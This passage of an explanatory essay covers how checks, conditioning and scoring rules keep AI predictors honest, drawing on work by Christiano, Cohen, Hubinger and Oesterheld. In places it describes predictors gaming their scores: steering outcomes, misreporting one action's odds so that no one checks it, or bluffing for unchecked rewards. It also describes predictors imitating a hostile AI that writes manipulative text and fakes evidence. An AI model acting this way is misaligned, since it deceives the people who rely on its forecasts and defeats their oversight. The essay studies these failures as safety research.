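To set a rate, developers also need to know how much harm a wrong answer does and how quickly the predictor learns from a correction. Christiano's *Handling adversarial errors* explains that if a learner gets feedback on 1% of its decisions, each mistake seen in training comes after an average of 99 bad decisions that got no feedback. Ten such mistakes mean about 1,000 bad decisions in total.

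If developers check a random fraction c of predictions, the predictor needs n corrections before it stops making an error, and each wrong answer does harm h, then the expected total harm is nh/c. To keep this within a tolerable level H, they need to check at a rate of at least nh/H. If each error costs $1,000 and they can tolerate a loss of $20,000, they need a 5% rate when one correction is enough and a 50% rate when it takes ten. If it takes thirty, the formula gives 150%, so even checking everything isn't enough. Slow labels increase the harm, because the predictor can repeat the error while people wait for the result.

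The formula assumes that people act on an answer before it is checked. If they can instead wait for the check to finish, a predictor that attempts a single harmful answer succeeds with probability 1 − c, and the required checking rate becomes 1 − H/h. For a possible loss of $1 billion and a tolerable expected loss of $1 million, the required rate is 99.9%.

Developers can sometimes learn more from a small sample by estimating how likely each case is to go wrong. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability that a given request would produce a harmful answer, even when a typical answer was harmless. They fitted a curve to the ten highest probabilities in the sample and extended it to many more requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten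 of the true risk.

The forecasts assume that test requests and later requests come from the same source. Drawing test requests at random from real use would ensure this. But the method also relies on warning signs appearing in the sample, and a predictor that answers perfectly except on ten chosen cases may produce none.

### Asking when the hypotheses disagree

Random checks use most of their labels on cases where the answer was never in doubt. An alternative is to ask for a label when plausible hypotheses disagree. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) develops this approach for a system that imitates a person, called the demonstrator.

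The imitator has a list of models of the demonstrator and updates their weights whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step it ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if the model's weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it, where α is a small number the developers choose. For each possible action, the imitator takes the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

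Suppose the imitator has kept two models and must say whether a program is safe. One model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.6. The imitator gives each answer the lower of the two models' probabilities, so it says "unsafe" with probability 0.6 and "safe" with probability 0.1, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability of 0.3. If one model is certain of "unsafe" and the other of "safe", both minimums are zero and the imitator always asks. With an α of 1/1000 or less, even a predictor that gave the true hypothesis only 1/1000 of the weight would keep that hypothesis, and would therefore ask about a dangerous program.

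Let w be the starting weight of the true model and A the number of possible actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays among the kept ones forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. They also bound the imitator's queries. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

A × (24/w + 12)/α³.

Because this sum is finite, queries become rarer over time, though they may never stop. By a further theorem, an event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge, although the bound on its probability may be much higher.

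The bound on queries is very loose. If w is 1/1000, an α of 1/100,000 gives a 99% chance of keeping the true model throughout, and with two possible actions the bound is about 5 × 10¹⁹ queries. In Cohen and colleagues' toy example, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, and the imitator has about half a million candidate models of the agent's choices. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator made about 487 queries per run on average, and no client quit. The theorem's bound for this example is above 10⁵⁰ queries if all the models start with equal weight.

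In a comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post that introduced the work, Christiano described a case where the imitator can't avoid making many queries. Suppose there are N equally weighted hypotheses about a person, only one of them true, and N dangerous decisions. On each decision, exactly one hypothesis disagrees with all the others. On one decision, that hypothesis is the true one and the others all predict a catastrophic action. On the rest, it is wrong. The imitator can't tell in advance which decision is which, so it has to query the person on every one. The number of queries therefore grows in proportion to 1/w, where w is the true hypothesis's weight, and Christiano thought w might be less than 2^(−10¹⁴).

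Cohen's side accepted the example but thought it didn't reflect how real learning would go. Most wrong models would fail on the first paragraph of text they tried to predict, so each early observation would rule out a large share of them. Later, the amount of checking needed would depend on how much weight treacherous models have compared with the true one.

Another commenter proposed a rule that needs fewer queries and uses this ratio directly. It assumes that the person's answers are predictable, that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ, and that all malign hypotheses together have at most ε. For a yes-or-no question, the predictor adds up the weight of the surviving hypotheses on each side. If one side leads by more than ε, or the other side has no weight left, the predictor gives that side's answer. Otherwise, it asks the person. The number of queries is roughly log(1/ε)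 + ε/δ, or about 17, ignoring constant factors, if malign hypotheses have at most 1% of the weight and the true one has at least 0.1%.

Christiano agreed that this settled the matter for predictable people, but he thought there was a significant probability that ε/δ was 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Under Xu's rough figures for the universal prior, malign hypotheses would instead be much less likely than the truth, so whether this rule is practical also depends on their length, which is disputed. Christiano also suspected that efficient learning programs run one hypothesis most of the time, in which case comparing many would take much more computation.

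Asking when uncertain also fails if every hypothesis the predictor considers is wrong in the same way, because the hypotheses then agree and the predictor doesn't ask. Cohen and colleagues assume that the true model is among the hypotheses, but acknowledge that this is often unrealistic. A random check can catch a confident mistake that all the hypotheses share, so it complements asking when uncertain.

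In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) describe an agent that asks for help both at random and when it is uncertain. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but starts out believing that a large loss is also possible. In an unfamiliar situation it can't rule out that loss, and if its expected value falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor. It also hands over control at random for a while, with a probability of 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million. It does this to learn from the mentors, not to catch errors. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost all steps. They also prove that its own policy never triggers certain simple events before a mentor has.

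### Where checks don't help

Random checks can support conclusions about all the questions that people could have labeled, but they don't make any other questions checkable. If the sample includes a question about whether a candidate would have beaten a different opponent, nobody can look up the answer. A predictor that recognizes such questions can also infer that it will never be scored on them. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking their oracle whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. Their design makes one hypothetical case checkable, the case where nobody reads the oracle's answer, because it sometimes makes that case happen.

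Irreversible errors are a different problem, because correction comes too late. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in some environments, a system that asks a mentor about a shrinking share of its decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even though the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible inputs into many regions, where an answer in one region reveals nothing about the others. The system never asks about most regions, so it has to guess in them.

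They avoid this result by adding two assumptions. The mentor's behavior must belong to a known class that a system could learn if mistakes were harmless, and an action that is safe in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones. Their algorithm queries the mentor at random, and also whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input on which the mentor chose the action the algorithm is about to take. Over time, both the share of decisions that need the mentor's help and the added risk of catastrophe go to zero.

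The bound on queries depends heavily on how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is about 100,000 queries for a million decisions if one number is enough, and about 720,000 if it takes ten. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to systems that also have to earn a high reward and can never start over.

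Random checking fails if the labels are wrong, even when errors are reversible. Random sampling ensures that the predictor does equally well on checked and unchecked cases, but only as measured by the labels, so the predictor will learn any predictable mistake the evaluator makes. Christiano says that with a strong predictor, any failure comes either from the predictor or from something that human oversight would also have missed. Longer reviews can reduce the second kind of failure, but not when the flaw is one that no reviewer can find.

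Each check is evidence only about the period it came from. If people stop checking on a known date, a predictor can be accurate until then and wrong afterwards. Continued checks let it adapt when the world changes, but Wei Dai warns that its answers may be very bad, and perhaps malign, while it adapts. A predictor might also predict that a hostile government or AI system will one day control its labels, and start giving answers that help that government or system.

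## Conditioning a predictor on observations that did not occur

Random checks can only cover cases that happen. But people often give a language model text that nobody has published, such as the opening of a report that doesn't exist, and have the model continue it. Hubinger and colleagues call this conditioning. The user supplies an observation, and the predictor estimates what else its "camera" (the process that produced its training data) would record if that observation were real.

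Conditioning a predictor on an observation that did not occur is useful because the user can choose the observation. For example, a user could supply the notes of a researcher starting a project and ask for the results a year later. To answer well, the predictor has to estimate what the researcher would discover in that year, even if the project never takes place.

The same freedom makes the answers impossible to score, since an invented document has no real next word to compare with the prediction.

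### From an observation back to its causes

Hubinger and colleagues picture a predictor as a network of hidden states of the world, some of which affect what the camera records. Given an observation, the predictor first infers the states that would most likely have produced it, a step they call back-inference. It then predicts other observations from those states. They offer this as a way to think about a predictor's answers, and a real model needn't contain such a network.

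Back-inference can change the predictor's estimate of the past. If we learn that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we can conclude that it was already there yesterday. What the predictor infers depends on what it already knows. Suppose it is told that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A predictor that knows little about him might infer that he wanted to be near his family. One that knows he grew up there might infer that there has been an earthquake, and would then predict a very different news report for the next day.

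An observation conditional is a request to predict what else would be observed if a given observation were made. It differs from a conditional on a fact. In the vault example, a user can supply a camera image of the diamond but can't directly supply the fact that the diamond is there.

Suppose that on a given night the diamond is safe with probability 90%, openly stolen with probability 9%, and stolen behind a perfect screen with probability 1%. An image of the diamond rules out only the open theft, so the probability that the diamond is safe rises to 90/91, or about 99%. Now the user also conditions on the alarm going off, which happens on 1% of safe nights and during 90% of thefts. The two remaining explanations have equal weights (0.90 × 0.01 and 0.01 × 0.90), so the probability that the diamond is safe falls to 50%, even though the image hasn't changed. If the user wanted to know what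 follows when the alarm sounds and the diamond is safe, half of the prediction would come from cases in which the diamond is gone.

The prediction in this example is correct given the observations, but those observations don't quite match the question the user had in mind.

Some invented cases allow a partial check. Hubinger and colleagues suggest giving a model an excerpt from an electromagnetism textbook, edited so that space has seven dimensions. The model might continue with science fiction, ignore the change and reproduce the real textbook, or work out the physics of seven dimensions. Physicists can calculate which equations would be correct, although no such textbook exists. For most hypothetical questions, people can only judge whether the predicted events fit what they know about how the world works.

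### A document dated in the future

Suppose a user wants research that people haven't done yet, and prompts a predictor with the heading of a 2050 article from the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The user hopes the predictor will work out how the field might develop by then. But all the training documents come from before some date, so the predictor may assign a higher probability to the article being written by a present-day author pretending to be in 2050 than to it being real. It would then write what that author would write.

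A predictor can assign some probability to documents written after its training data. That data covers many dates, and developers sometimes continue training an old model on newer text. But in early 2023, Hubinger and colleagues guessed that the models of the time mostly predicted text from an altered present rather than from the future. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the actual present even when they told it to write from a later date. They also tested whether a model would classify articles as authentic, but the results were hard to interpret because the model missed simple clues. It accepted an article about success in the US midterm elections dated to an odd-numbered year, which has no midterms, and a story about snow in New York dated to July.

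Those models are long out of date, but the ambiguity comes from the request itself and would face a much better predictor too.

One remedy is to train the model on documents in order of date, so that it always predicts text later than anything it has trained on. Forecasting the near future then resembles its training. But if the documents are close together in date, the model trains only on short-range forecasts, and if developers leave long gaps between them, it gets few examples. The questions in Turtel and colleagues' comparison of scoring rules, for example, each concerned a single event within a few months, whereas an article from 2050 depends on decades of events.

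Another remedy is to attach metadata, such as a date and web address, to every training document. A user can then prompt the model with metadata giving a date of 2050 and the address of a reliable website. This is harder to explain as part of a joke or story than a date in the text itself. Hubinger and colleagues suggest putting the metadata at random points in the documents, so that a user can start a metadata label anywhere in a text and have the model complete it. The completion shows which sources and dates the model assigns high probability to. If most of the probability goes to a fiction site, the user knows the prompt has failed.

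However, a label is only another observation and may be false. Suppose one training document in a million is wrongly labeled 2050, and the predictor gives a document a one-in-100-million chance of coming from 2050. Given that label, an error is then 100 times as likely as a real document from 2050. If the predictor has learned that its camera stopped recording in 2022, the chance of a real 2050 document is zero, and no improvement in the labels will help.

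Hubinger and colleagues therefore want developers to keep the training labels as accurate as possible and to make this commitment obvious to the model. Users could still supply invented labels after training, which works if the model predicts only what its training process would record. But a model that predicts any similar stream of data would learn that such streams contain false labels.

Predicting the future isn't clearly better than asking about an altered present. The future may contain dangerous AI systems whose writing would be unsafe to read. Asking about an altered present avoids some of that risk, but it limits users to what could plausibly happen now, and a sudden major scientific advance would need a strange explanation. Developers could remove from the training data the information that makes the advance implausible, but the model might then predict the effects of their filtering.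 Hubinger and colleagues don't favor either choice overall.

### Fiction and corroboration

A present-day document can also be fictional. *The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)*, a title Hubinger and colleagues invented, could belong to a serious book or to an April Fools' Day post. Small changes to a title can alter what kind of document the predictor expects. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it generated text stating that there was no single solution, which is probably typical of articles with that title. When they labeled the article a technical report from the Alignment Research Center, the model generated text that claimed a full solution and outlined one in general terms. It is unclear from this output whether the text was the model's best attempt at a solution or only its prediction of how such a report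 would sound.

Hubinger and colleagues propose adding observations that a joke wouldn't produce. The textbook could still be online several days later, reliable newspapers could report on it, and researchers could publish signed statements that its solution works. Suppose the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the textbook is fictional, and the user adds three independent observations, each 20 times as likely if the textbook is real. Together they multiply the odds that it is real by 8,000, so the odds become 8 to 1 that it is real.

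Adding more reports makes ordinary fiction a less likely explanation, but it doesn't help against the possibility that one source invented everything. Somebody who fakes a textbook can also fake the news reports, so more reports don't count against that explanation. Here that explanation is correct, because the user made them all up.

Extra detail also creates more opportunities for mistakes. If an invented video subtly violates the laws of physics, the predictor may infer that it comes from an animated film. The user could have another AI system produce a more consistent video, but the predictor might recognize it as AI-generated. Supplying less detail may be safer. For example, the user could supply the observation that an image classifier has reported a dog, instead of an image of the dog, and leave the predictor to fill in the rest.

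### Recognizing a prompt

The true explanation of an invented observation is that somebody typed it to get a prediction. A language model can assign probability to this explanation because its training text contains prompts and other models' answers. The less likely the observation is to occur naturally, the more probability the model should give to its being a prompt. The model might then simply extend the prompt, as a matching-stream predictor would.

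Even a predictor with the intended camera could make this mistake. If its training data includes websites that publish collections of prompts, the supplied text may be most likely to appear in such a collection. Developers could remove those collections from the data, or users could add details that point to a different source.

A related problem arises when a model continues its own writing. Language models usually produce text one piece at a time and add each piece to the input for the next, so after a few pages most of the input is their own output. If a model's predictions take this into account, the best prediction of the next word is whatever the model is about to write, and accuracy no longer favors any particular answer. For example, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 90% and then writes "yes" 90% of the time has predicted accurately. A probability of 10% would have been just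 as accurate, because the model would then have written "yes" 10% of the time.

Developers could try to hide that the input is a prompt. They might train a second model to distinguish prompts from real documents and use only the prompts it classifies as real. This requires the second model to be at least as good as the predictor at telling the two apart. Developers could also leave out any detail that would be hard to fake, but the omissions might reveal that the input is a prompt.

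Hubinger and colleagues doubt that hiding can succeed, because some things are easier to check than to produce. Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. A computer can check two proposed factors almost instantly by multiplying them, but finding them is extremely hard. A real document from the future might contain the factors, but nobody today can put them in an invented one. Similarly, a model's own writing may be easier to recognize than to make indistinguishable from real text.

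The RSA-2048 example still holds. The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* listed the number as unfactored on December 1, 2026. A day earlier, Paganini (2026), in *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim*, reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency was looking into a claim that someone had cracked it, but that there was no public evidence of this. Individual examples can expire, however. The largest of these challenge numbers with known factors is RSA-896. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published its two 135-digit factors after finding them in September with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. An invented document couldn't have included those factors before they were found, but now anyone can copy them. RSA-2048 seems unlikely to be factored soon by the same method, since *Is RSA broken?* estimates that it would take about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896.

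RSA-2048 shows that a perfect disguise is sometimes impossible, but few real documents contain the factors of large numbers, so their absence reveals little. Cryptographically signed statements from researchers are a more practical example, because anyone can verify a signature but a user can't forge one without the researcher's private key. A predictor that can check signatures could therefore detect that some of the evidence meant to make the textbook look real is fake. It would still have to run the check, and training might not reward that if signatures rarely help predict the next word.

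The alternative is a model that recognizes the prompt and still answers as if the observation had appeared in its training data. Hubinger and colleagues think this is plausible, but they are unsure how strongly training favors it over continuing the prompt. AI companies have a commercial reason to solve this problem, but less reason to care which author the model predicts, as long as the answer is good.

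### Work too good for a human author

In another early test, GPT-3.5 wrote an article about the future of AI and attributed it to an AI writer at the end. When the researchers asked for the author at the start of the article, it named "Sophia". The article's content may have made an AI author seem more likely, but the model's further training after pretraining could also have made it more inclined to call itself an AI.

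This attribution becomes more common as AI improves, as Hubinger and colleagues illustrate with chess. If somebody described an exceptionally strong game, the players would almost certainly have been outstanding humans in 1990 but computers by 2022.

Bayes' rule shows how this happens. The weight of each explanation is the share of games played by that kind of player, multiplied by the chance that one of that player's games is exceptionally strong. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

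| | 1990 | 2022, same share of computer games | 2022, larger share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of games played by computers | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that a computer game is exceptionally strong | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| Chance that a human game is exceptionally strong | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Probability that computers played a given exceptionally strong game | 0.1% | 98% | 99.8% |

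The middle column shows that greater skill is enough to reverse the attribution, even if computers still play few of the games. Asking for an exceptionally strong game matters just as much, because with the numbers in the last column, computers played only about 5% of the games that aren't exceptionally strong.

In chess, a predictor that imitates a computer does little harm, but the danger is greater when the likely author is an AI system with its own aims. Suppose a user asks for a full solution to AI alignment published within a year. People are unlikely to produce one that quickly, but a hostile AI system might publish something that only looks like a solution, to manipulate its readers. If the predictor assigns a higher probability to the hostile system, its best prediction is the manipulative text.

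This is a problem even if the predictor isn't very intelligent and its training data contains no such system. The predictor only has to assign some probability to such a system existing. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a person who tries hard to write what a hostile superintelligence would write. That person's advice would be untrustworthy, even with only human intelligence behind it.

### Making a human author more likely

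The simplest remedy is to ask for a weaker game, such as one at the level of a strong club player. Suppose that one in ten human games and every computer game reach that level. If computers play 10% of all games, the probability that a computer played the requested game falls from 99.8% to 53%. If they play 1%, it falls to 9%. The drawbacks are that the game is weaker and that a computer may still have played it.

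Hubinger and colleagues suggest working through a list of increasingly demanding requests and stopping when the answers no longer improve. Beyond that point, a more extreme request makes an AI author more likely without improving the model's work. But somebody has to measure the improvement, which is easy for chess moves and hard for research that readers can't evaluate, where a persuasive mistake might look like progress.

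Users could also describe a world in which advanced AI is unlikely. They might supply news reports that a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips, or that a nuclear war has set civilization back but left some researchers able to continue their work. The events only have to be plausible enough for the predictor to accept, and disruptive enough that people, rather than AI, would still be doing the research decades later.

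The weakness is that a powerful AI may already exist. Suppose the predictor gives a probability of 0.1% to a hostile AI system that can fake any news report, while the supplied reports would otherwise have a chance of 1 in 10,000. If the system would certainly fake those reports, the odds are about 10 to 1 that it did. No further news about the future can lower the probability that such a system exists below what it was at the start. Hubinger and colleagues assume that the system would know exactly what to fake, and acknowledge that this is too pessimistic. If there were only a 1% chance that it would fake these particular reports, the odds would be about 10 to 1 against it. (The possibility that the predictor's data come from a simulation sets a similar limit.)

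Developers could reduce the initial probability by training a model only on older text, from a time when powerful AI was less likely to exist, but they would lose all the newer data. If they included the newer data but asked about a different past, the question would contradict the training data. Text up to 2022 contains plenty of evidence that there was no nuclear war in 2020, so a model trained on it may treat a report of one as fiction or manipulation.

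Another option is to remove AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model learns that its camera never records such text. A few missed documents would undermine that lesson. Even a perfect filter might not help, since an AI system could still influence the data by persuading people to write particular things.

Splitting a large project into short, separate requests makes each one less unusual, but it creates more chances for failure. If each request has an independent 1% chance of producing a hostile AI's text, a hundred requests have a 63% chance of producing at least one such text. The user also can't safely feed the results of one request into the next, because a year's worth of research that appears overnight is even less likely to come from people than the same research spread over a year.

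Who wrote the answer would matter less if it were a proof that a computer could check, since such a proof is valid whoever produced it. Hubinger and colleagues don't rely on this, because the text might still influence its readers and because most of the answers people want can't be written as proofs. For example, a forecast of how a policy would have worked can't be proved this way.

### Are assistants still conditional predictors?

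These remedies all assume the model is still estimating what its camera would record. But most people use assistants that companies have trained further, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. After that training, the model may no longer be a predictor in this sense.

Hubinger and colleagues call the more convenient possibility the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis". On this view, the training only adds a condition, such as that the text is a helpful answer, and the model still predicts what would occur given that condition.

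A mathematical result by Korbak and colleagues, which they discuss, supports this view. Developers often penalize a model for moving away from its original probabilities. If P(x) is the original probability of an answer x, r(x) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the best achievable policy gives x a probability proportional to

P(x) × e^(r(x)/β).

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward in place of the evidence. Suppose the original model gives a vague answer 90% of the time and a specific one 10% of the time. A rater has a 10% chance of approving a vague answer and a 90% chance of approving a specific one, and the reward is the logarithm of that probability. When β is 1, the two answers become equally likely, as if the model had been conditioned on the rater's approval. When β is 0.5, the specific answer gets 90%, as if two independent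 raters had approved. With no penalty, the model always gives the specific answer, regardless of its original estimate.

The result describes the best possible policy, which actual training may not reach. Under the formula, a model should keep producing different kinds of answers that are equally good, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that after RLHF, models often settle on one successful kind and stop producing the others.

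Even if the hypothesis is correct, the developers may not know which condition they have built in. High rewards for helpfulness are consistent with both "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". Both conditions make an AI the author, which the careful requests were meant to avoid.

The hypothesis might be false for two reasons. First, to predict people, a model has to represent how they plan and pursue goals. Training on rewards could reuse those representations to choose the model's own outputs and discard the rest of the prediction. Second, a prompt supplies the condition from outside, but after RLHF the network has to contain it. A complicated description of the right kind of helpful assistant might take more information to store than a simple goal combined with the ability to work out what earns reward.

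Mixing ordinary text prediction into the later training would help preserve the model's ability to predict, but it wouldn't prove that the assistant uses this ability when it answers questions. Tests of behavior are also hard to interpret, because a predictor that imitates an ambitious person will appear ambitious. Hubinger and colleagues suggest comparing the model with people, since a model that pursues goals much more strongly than people do is probably not just predicting a person, though a model that hides its aims could still pass this test.

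The effect of training on rewards also depends on where the rewards come from. Turtel and colleagues based rewards on later events, and their forecasters improved, but some of Bottman and Oblomkov's models learned to bluff when an unchecked verdict earned a reward. A hypothetical case has no later outcome, so developers who train an assistant on such cases have to base the reward on someone's judgment of the answer. The assistant may then learn to predict that judgment instead of what would happen in the hypothetical case.

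## Predictions that change what people do

A forecast of heavy traffic can send drivers onto another road, and a forecast that a bank will fail can lead its customers to withdraw their money. These are examples of performative prediction, in which publishing a prediction changes the outcome it is about. People can still score such a prediction, but when a prediction can affect the outcome, a proper scoring rule no longer guarantees that the predictor gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes.

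Social scientists argued for much of the 20th century about whether anyone can predict events that the predictions themselves affect. Recent machine learning work mostly studies a two-step cycle, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it, in which developers optimize a model and then its deployment shifts the data. For faithfulness, the narrower question is whether a predictor can ever score better by reporting something other than its best estimate.

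### Reports that come true once published

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's probability that a bank will suffer a run. If the published figure is below 50%, most customers leave their money in the bank, and the probability of a run is 20%. If the figure is 50% or more, many customers withdraw their money, and the probability is 95%. Either 20% or 95% would therefore be correct once published.

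Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call such a report a fixed point. They use fixed points as their standard of honesty, because a fixed point equals what the predictor itself expects to happen after publication. (Their own version of the bank example has three, at 10%, 60% and 90%.)

Both reports about the bank are honest in this sense, but the first has an expected Brier penalty of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, while the second has one of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. A predictor that chooses the report with the lower expected penalty will announce 95% and cause the run.

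Sometimes no report is correct, because the report changes the outcome. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) imagines an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Patients of a certain type die with probability 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. Any report above 70% therefore lowers their risk to 20%, and any other report leaves it at 90%. The best-scoring report is exactly 70%, because it is the highest report that doesn't trigger the extra care and so the closest to the resulting 90% risk.

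This happens because the risk jumps at the 70% threshold. If the true probability changes smoothly with the report, at least one fixed point exists. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) uses a different standard, outcome indistinguishability, which requires only that certain tests can't distinguish the predictions from reality. It shows that, by this standard, social events can always be predicted efficiently and accurately, however the predictions influence them, but that the resulting predictions are often undesirable.

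### How far the best-scoring report can be from the truth

Even when there is only one fixed point, a predictor can usually get a better score by reporting something else. The expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p) + (p − q)², where p is the true probability and q is the report. Normally the predictor controls only q, but if publishing the report affects p, the predictor can also reduce the first term by making the outcome more certain. A small misreport adds very little to the second term, because the error is squared, while the first term falls roughly in proportion to the change in p.

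For example, suppose an event has a fixed point at 70%, and every percentage point added to the report raises the true probability by a quarter of a point. Reporting 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.21. Reporting 80% raises the true probability to 72.5% and lowers the expected penalty to 0.725 × 0.275 + 0.075² = 0.205, the lowest possible. The best-scoring report therefore overstates the true probability by 7.5 points.

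Oesterheld and colleagues prove limits on this error. Let L be the largest change in the true probability per unit of change in the report, which is 0.25 in the example. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, the best-scoring report satisfies

|q − p| ≤ L × |q − 1/2|.

The error is therefore at most L/2. In the example, the limit is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, which equals the error found above. If L is below 1, there is a single fixed point, and the best-scoring report is within L/(2(1 − L)) of it. For other scoring rules, the error is at most L times a ratio. The numerator measures how much an honest forecaster's expected score changes as the event becomes more or less certain, and the denominator measures how sharply the rule penalizes misreporting.

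Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, if the way the world responds is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point (leaving aside reports of 0 and 1). In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 random linear responses, the best-scoring report was on average 0.10 away from the resulting probabilities and 0.15 away from the fixed point.

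A different scoring rule can help with yes-or-no questions. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) presents a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in a mathematical model that includes audits. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for any given L, some proper scoring rule keeps the error arbitrarily small, but the stakes must then vary enormously. A human expert might lose millions of dollars for an error near 67% and a few cents for the same error near 50%, and an AI model trained this way might predict badly near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can push the error below a minimum that is roughly proportional to L when L is small.

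### When training creates a motive to steer

These results assume that the predictor chooses its report by taking into account everything the report will cause. Ordinary training doesn't directly produce such a predictor. Developers train the model on past events, whose outcomes it can't change, and they hold the recorded outcome fixed when computing each adjustment to the model.

The same is true if developers later retrain the model on outcomes that its published predictions affected. In the bank example, if a predictor starts at 30%, runs would occur 20% of the time, and retraining would move it to 20% rather than 95%, even though 95% scores better. Under suitable conditions, repeated retraining converges to a fixed point, but which one it reaches depends on where it starts. Hudson's intensive care unit example has no fixed point, so the predictions would keep crossing the 70% line.

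Hudson lists four ways in which a motive to steer could still arise:

- The model searches over possible reports and picks the one with the best expected score, either because developers designed it to or because it learned to.
- Something other than gradient descent (the usual method of adjusting a network in small steps) selects among models. Developers might train many models and keep the best scorers, or customers might buy the most accurate one.
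- A model trained only on past data generalizes to steering when people use it somewhere its reports can change the outcome.
- Developers build powerful models by some process that doesn't rely on gradient-based updates at all.

Reinforcement learning on live forecasts is a further risk because it reinforces any report that scored well, including one that scored well by changing the outcome. Turtel and colleagues' forecasters couldn't learn to change outcomes in training because the events they predicted had already happened.

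In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) argues that the danger lies in the choice among fixed points, the predictions that would come true if announced, and not in influence itself, since people consult an oracle in order to act on its answer. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. Announcing 10% would make 10% true, and the same goes for 80% and 90%. The question doesn't determine which figure to give, so by giving one the oracle makes a decision about her company. Heitzig also rejects using a counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody read the answer, because the founder has read it.

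Under the proposal, the oracle reports a set of probabilities by a rule that leaves it no choice. A reader might act on any part of the set alone, and each such reading leads to some true probability. The oracle must report the smallest set that consists of exactly those probabilities. For simple questions, this set is an interval. Suppose an event has a 40% chance if the oracle gives no answer, and publishing q makes the true probability 0.3 + 0.5q. Publishing 40% makes it 50%, publishing 50% makes it 55%, and so on toward 60%. The oracle then reports "40% to 60%".

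The smallest set can leave out some fixed points. Heitzig's variant includes all of them, but for the startup it would give an interval at least as wide as 10% to 90%, which is of little use to the founder. Proper scoring rules also don't extend easily to sets, so training a predictor to report sets is harder.

### One prediction for each action

Another approach is to ask what would happen under each action people might take in response to a prediction. A prediction usually affects the outcome through those actions, so specifying the action removes the effect. The intensive care unit could ask for the risk of death with extra care and without it. The answers, 20% and 90%, are correct whatever the staff decide.

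*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) works out when this is enough. If we know only which variables affect which, we can't be sure that a correct forecast exists unless the forecast can affect the outcome only through the specified action. The action therefore has to be described in detail. In Hudson's example, someone asks how much they would enjoy lunch at each of several restaurants but doesn't specify the dish. The predictor can still influence what they order. If it predicts that they won't enjoy the meal, for instance, they might order something cheap.

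Asking about each action creates a new problem, because people take only one action and can score only the prediction for that one. Suppose action A succeeds with probability 0.6 and action B with probability 0.1, and the decision maker takes whichever has the higher reported probability. The table shows the outcomes when the predictor reports honestly and when it understates A's probability.

| Report for A | Report for B | Action taken | True chance of success | Expected Brier penalty |
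| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | A | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | B | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The predictor scores better by giving a false answer about A, because B's failure is easier to predict than A's success. The false answer reduces the chance of success from 60% to 10%, and nobody finds out, because nobody tries A. Because its answer about B is accurate, the predictor's record over many such decisions would look perfectly calibrated. The question about A can't be checked because of the false answer itself, not because of outside circumstances as in the earlier examples.

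The same thing can happen in intensive care. If the predictor reports honestly, patients get the extra care and the predictor's expected penalty is 0.16. If it claims that the extra care would raise the risk above 90%, the staff withhold that care and the predictor's expected penalty falls to 0.09.

The Brier score shares this problem with every other scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no such rule can guarantee that a decision maker takes the best action if they rely on a single predictor and always choose the action with the best prediction.

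### Taking every action some of the time

One fix comes from research on decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. In a decision market, experts take turns revising the predicted outcomes of each action. The decision maker then acts on the final predictions, and each expert earns the difference between their score and the previous expert's.

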